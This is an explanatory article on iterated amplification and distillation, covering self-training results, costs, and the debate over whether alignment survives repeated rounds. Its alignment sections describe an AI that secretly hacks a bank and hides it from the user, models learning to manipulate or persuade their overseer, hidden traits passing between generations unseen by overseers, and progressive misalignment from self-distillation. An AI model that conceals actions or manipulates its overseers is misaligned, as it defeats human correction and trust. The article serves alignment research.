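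Steady progress is easier to explain when an outside verifier checks the model's answers. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that trains only on answers the verifier accepts. As the model improves, more of its answers pass, which gives it more data for the next round. The accuracy they can guarantee rises and then levels off below 100%, and it rises only if the model starts out neither too weak nor too strong for the task. The loop can run short of useful data, but the verifier prevents it from training on a unanimous wrong answer. *RISE* also uses outcome rewards to steer its model's self-teaching towards correct reasoning, and it outperformed both self-distillation and ordinary training on those rewards.

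Outside information does not guarantee stability, though. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulator. After each attempt, the model writes a summary that includes whether it succeeded. A frozen copy that can read the summary acts as the teacher, and the student learns to imitate it without seeing the summary. The student then makes new attempts and becomes the next teacher. The table shows success rates on unfamiliar tasks for an eight-billion-parameter model that started at 57.0%.

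| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEL, an existing method | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| SDPO, an existing method | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |

Both existing methods improved the model at first but eventually left it worse than it began. Jin and colleagues traced much of the decline to the teacher. Learning to act without summaries made the model worse at using them, so the teacher weakened with each cycle. In a test with a smaller model and a fixed set of summaries, success with the summaries fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third. ReSAIL focuses training on the steps where the summary matters most, and penalises changes in how the model behaves when it has a summary. With that penalty, success with summaries rose from 58.9% to 70.3%.

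Iterated amplification could fail in the same way. A model might learn to answer hard questions directly while getting worse at the subquestions H needs answered next. The 2018 experiments guarded against this by training on both kinds of question throughout. Three cycles are also too few to show that ReSAIL's gains would continue.

### Deep Cogito's models

The AI company Deep Cogito says it trains its language models by iterated distillation and amplification. In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), it describes amplification as spending more computation to get a better answer, for example by reasoning at length, checking answers or sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model to produce the better answer directly. No human splits up questions in this description, so the method is closer to the self-training loops above than to Christiano's scheme.

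*Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that the company's largest model matched DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, with 60% shorter chains of reasoning. Successful distillation should let a model reach comparable answers with less search, as this one did. The company says its first eight models cost less than $3.5 million in total.

But these announcements compare finished models with competitors. To show that gains compound, Deep Cogito would have to report how the same model performed after each round and what information was used to select its training answers. Much of the models' ability also came from other companies' models. The first ones started from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and a later one, Cogito v2.1, is a retrained DeepSeek model, as The Decoder reported in *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek*. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Cogito*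 lists no source for the data Deep Cogito used to retrain that model.

### What the loop costs

A stable loop must also be affordable. Christiano's target was for training to cost 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20% more than for an unsafe model of the same ability. The second term is the cost of the overseer, consulted once per ten thousand calls to A at 1,000 times the cost of a call. The total is very sensitive to how often developers consult the overseer. At one consultation per hundred calls, the overseer alone would add 1,000%, and training would cost about eleven times as much as for the unsafe model.

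In the 2018 experiments, producing the amplified answers roughly doubled the computation needed to train A. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to A and as many to the model imitating H. A trained on each answer about ten times, which took roughly as much computation as producing it. Using each answer more often would lower the overhead, but A might then be training on answers from a weaker version of itself. If H were a person who took five minutes per call, the 24,000 calls for the shortest-path problem would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

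Repeated rounds could also make training more expensive. If every round trained a new model from scratch at the same cost, ten rounds would cost ten times as much as one. Christiano noted that earlier models might be cheaper to train. If each took a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier rounds together would add only about 25% to the final model's training time. The 2018 experiments avoided the problem by training a single model, A, continuously.

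Some recent loops need little extra computation by these standards. Majority voting adds none to the kind of reinforcement learning that Shafayat and colleagues used, because that training already produces many answers per question. ReSAIL increased the computation for a training cycle from 4.33 to 5.32 GPU-hours, or 23%. Neither figure includes what it would take to make distillation safe, which could be much more. One commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post gave a 3% chance that building a highly capable system with safe iterated amplification would take at most 1.2 times as long as building one without safety restrictions, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long.

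## Alignment: whether good intentions survive repeated rounds

A system could gain ability in every round and still end up working against the people who built it. Christiano's argument that it won't has a starting point and two steps:

1. H is aligned.
2. If A is aligned, then H working with many copies of A is aligned.
3. If Amplify(H, A) is aligned, then the model that learns from it is aligned.

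If both steps always hold, every later model is also aligned, so nobody has to check directly whether the final, most capable one can be trusted. A can be incompetent, for example by giving silly answers to unfamiliar questions, and still count as aligned, as long as it isn't trying to do something H would not want.

In his March 2017 post, Christiano wrote that nobody had formalised either step, and that it might be impossible to do so completely. Step 2 depends on how H combines the work, and step 3 depends on how the developers train A.

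### Whether a team inherits the aims of its members

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objects mainly to step 2. When he asked Christiano what a large amplified system would look like before distillation, Christiano described people who live for a day and pass along one another's phone numbers, none of them seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for arranging Chinese symbols, so that the room he sits in produces fluent replies. If someone asks the room what it would like to eat, the man's own tastes have no effect on the answer.

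In the same way, thousands of kind people could each carry out one step of a computer program that designs a weapon. Their kindness would make no difference, because none of them could tell what the program was doing. Letting them break the rules would not help, since they would not know when to do so.

Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He replied that misalignment is caused specifically by some process in the system that searches for harmful results or for whatever scores well on the wrong measure. He wants to start with agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat.

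Yudkowsky described how a team of aligned agents could end up running a misaligned search. If the team generates a huge number of plans and keeps those its members approve of most strongly, a plan that manipulates the members may win more approval than a good one. Christiano accepted that this could happen, which would put the scheme "back to square one". The same problem limits his idea of replacing insight with many random proposals, since such a search is only as safe as the check on each proposal.

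*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique from the same period, shows how an ordinary way of using A could start an unintended search for plans that persuade H. H asks many copies of A for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next A to quickly produce whatever H accepts. After a few rounds, A may have become very good at persuading H. Screening for corrupted models creates a similar pressure, because it favours any model that looks uncorrupted.

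Another objection in the critique concerns the phrase "preserve alignment". A spam filter is safe partly because it can do so little. Each new A takes on harder tasks and has more options than the last, so good behaviour on the old tasks is not enough. In later rounds H also relies on A for summaries and forecasts, and even if these contain only true statements, A's selection of them can push H towards almost any decision.

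### Corrigibility

Christiano responds to many of these worries by aiming for corrigibility instead of a complete and correct set of values. An AI with slightly wrong values might resist correction, but one that is slightly bad at keeping people in control would probably still let them fix it. He hopes this creates a "basin of attraction", in which a system that starts out close enough to what people want moves closer as they correct it.

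Wei Dai doubted that A could learn corrigibility from small pieces of work, for the same reason that translation suffers when each person sees only a fragment. People need to see a request in context to work out what the user means or would object to. Someone who sees only a fragment will take it too literally and may not notice that it is ambiguous. Larger pieces would let people make these judgments but would bring back the risk of manipulative inputs.

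Dai described an AI that secretly hacks into a bank after a user asks it to make money, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano classed this as incompetence, but the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to object. He thought developers could more plausibly prevent such active concealment than teach an AI everything a user cares about.

The distinction can be subtle. In an earlier post, Christiano had a worker estimate the user's values and then ask what behaviour was best according to those values. He later called this the wrong question, because a worker who treats the estimate as final has no reason to check it and may come to see the user's ability to interfere as an obstacle. He argued that the worker should instead ask what to do given that the estimate is only a best guess. Dai had assumed that the original wording already allowed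 for this uncertainty. Two specialists read the same instruction differently, so H could easily make the same mistake somewhere in a very large tree of questions.

### Exact and inexact imitation

Step 3 would be easy to defend if A copied H exactly, since the copy would be as trustworthy as H. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in the scheme. Developers can usually test whether a system does what they asked, but not whether it does *only* that. In his example, anyone can run a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and see whether it works, but it is much harder to notice that the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not write such a program, so nobody would have to look for hidden behavior.

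But copying someone exactly usually takes more ability than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats Shūsaku, a nineteenth-century master, is easier than building one whose play a scholar could not distinguish from his. Yudkowsky concluded that a learner able to copy people faithfully would already be superintelligent. If so, developers would need a dangerous AI before they could build the safe one, and in later rounds that AI would have to copy whole teams.

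The safety of an inexact copy depends on the kind of error. A copy just like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent would probably be safe. Requiring only that people cannot distinguish the copy from a human gives no protection against anything they cannot detect, such as the phone signals.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said that he did not rely on it. His copies could make many mistakes as long as they were not pursuing harmful results. To ensure this, he proposed two techniques:

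- **Informed oversight.** The overseer sees how A arrived at an action as well as the action itself. Amplify(H, A) should be more capable than the model it trains, and A could share its weights with a second model that explains what A is doing. For the Rubik's Cube program, the overseer would want an account of what each part is for.
- **Training for worst-case behaviour.** Developers look for situations in which A would do something terrible, even if these never come up in ordinary training. They can try to provoke failures deliberately, prove that certain failures cannot happen, or study A's internal workings.

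Christiano wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either informed oversight or reliability proved impossible. In December 2021 he explained to Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP why good average behaviour is not enough. A system might pass every test and then, once in a quadrillion decisions, start killing everyone. If no single decision can do much harm, developers can notice bad behaviour and retrain the model. Otherwise, they may not get the chance to retrain it after the first failure.

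Yudkowsky expects such failures because evolution selected people for spreading their genes but gave them hundreds of other goals. Christiano replied that developers can take precautions that were absent in evolution. They can test a model in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions, and they can use an overseer about as capable as the model. He compared the task to breeding animals for docility, which he thought easier than breeding them to care about one precise goal.

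Even if these techniques work, they may leave A less capable. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* called safe distillation the hardest part of the scheme. Safe training has to exclude some models and some ways of finding them, so a competitor that used the same scheme with the strongest unrestricted training would probably get a more capable system. The commenter concluded that the scheme would also need government action. This argument shows that safety is likely to reduce capability, but not by how much. Christiano hoped that deliberately provoking failures would also improve performance, and that deferring to people might not become much harder to learn as A's other tasks became harder.

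### How small failure rates grow

Suppose that A gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. H uses ten of A's answers to produce one of their own, any harmful answer spoils the result, and the failures are independent. If A then copies the amplified system perfectly, the failure rate over three rounds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Each round puts ten times as much work into every answer, which is why the rate grows and also why ability is supposed to grow.

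*Reliability amplification* is meant to counteract this. In its simplest form, H puts each subquestion to several copies of A and takes the majority answer. If three copies fail independently with probability p, at least two of them fail with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 0.1%, that is about three in a million. If H relies on ten such answers, H fails about 0.003% of the time, so the amplified system is more reliable than A, and the failure rate keeps falling in later rounds. But A has to be fairly reliable to begin with. With three votes and ten subquestions, the break-even failure rate is about 3.5%. If A started at 5%, the rate would rise to 7%, 13% and 39% over the next three rounds.

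The calculation also assumes that the copies fail on different questions, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same ones. If 0.1% of questions mislead every copy, the vote on those questions is unanimous and wrong, and the failure rate again rises to 1%, 10% and 63%. Deliberate misbehaviour is especially hard to outvote, because a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises may do so in every copy at once.

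Using voters that differ might help. Christiano once suggested training a large and diverse set of predictors and comparing them, so that an honest one could expose the others. Yudkowsky calculated that a million predictors would make the scheme take a million times as much computation. Christiano agreed that this would rule it out, and by 2018 he had become pessimistic about versions that needed less computation.

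### Traits that pass from model to model

Researchers have recently begun to measure what happens to a model's tendencies when they train the next model on its output. No person splits up questions in these experiments, so they test step 3 but provide little evidence about step 2.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can spread through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In one version, researchers tell a model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens most consistently when both models derive from the same original model, as successive versions of A probably would. If so, H could approve every answer A gives and still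 pass on a tendency that H would reject.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and found that it disappeared when all the weights were trained. But *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits could also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. That study tested five animal preferences in one small model, and transmission was strong for only two of them.

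Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations. They used LoRA to make three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model prefer owls. Each copy continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter removed any output that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on what remained and produced the numbers for its successor. The researchers then asked the models to choose an animal:

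| Model | Answers that mentioned an owl |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| Owl-preferring models | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% |

So the trait faded slowly, but a model could also have it without showing it in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the default instructions that normally precede a conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But on all 20 test questions, their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-preferring models' activity did. When the researchers added the tenth generation's shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, again without the default instructions. An overseer who judged only A's answers would have missed the trait, which supports Christiano's view that oversight has to include A's internal workings. The percentages apply only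 to these three chains, two of which the researchers chose because most of their output passed the filter.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied seven traits, including flattery and contempt for humanity. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) When each generation was a fresh copy trained to imitate its predecessor, most traits held steady or faded. In experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth could depend on tiny details. One model's superstitious optimism grew when its first training set had 24 examples, but nearly vanished when it had 26. Models whose traits grew also tended to become incoherent, and one ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

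By contrast, traits grew under a wide range of settings when Roe and colleagues trained a single model continuously to prefer its own latest answers to those of the initial model. The model often stayed fairly coherent as the traits grew. Restarting from the initial model in each cycle mostly prevented the growth.

That matters for iterated amplification because Christiano came to prefer distillation by reward, and because training a single A continuously is the obvious way to save computation. Both choices bring the scheme closer to the conditions in which traits grew. But in this experiment the newer answer always counted as better, whatever its quality. H would presumably reject open contempt for humanity but might well reward flattery.

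*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) is the most direct challenge to step 3. The researchers started with a model that refused harmful requests and trained it on its own safe answers, adding a harmless cue. Each trained model became the teacher for the next, and the models grew steadily more misaligned when tested on a wide range of harmful requests. A targeted search also found harmless training prompts that had the same effect. A safe teacher giving safe answers can therefore produce a less safe student. Because the researchers searched for those harmless prompts, the result doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

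In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and none adopted manipulation or power-seeking. But 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. This is only weak evidence about iterated amplification, because the models' weights never changed and Stroganov measured the content of the instructions, not the models' behavior.

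### Christiano's estimates

In 2017, Christiano put the chance of *eventual* success with model-free systems at "perhaps as high as 50%", counting a safe but uncompetitive system as a failure. The estimate did not cover systems that plan extensively using a model of the world, which he expected to be an obstacle. He thought the largest technical uncertainty was whether training could be robust enough to prevent malign behaviour in general, which is the problem in step 3.

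By the time of the interview with Filan, he had changed his approach. He regarded decomposition as a "crude upper bound" on what amplification and similar methods could train a model to do. Breaking a question into simpler ones won't reveal the height of the Eiffel Tower unless someone has measured it. Training puts many such facts into a model, and the finished model may be unable to retrace how it learned them. This is a problem for safety as well as ability, because an overseer who cannot retrace how A learned what it knows is not fully informed.

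Christiano was therefore considering a second search alongside decomposition. Developers would train a reference manual by keeping the contents that best helped people make predictions, and H would use it to answer questions. He thought a manual written in ordinary text could not hold everything a large neural network learns, so much of his work had turned to getting models to report what they know in terms people understand. In the same interview, he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure covers all AI development, so it does not update his estimate for this scheme.
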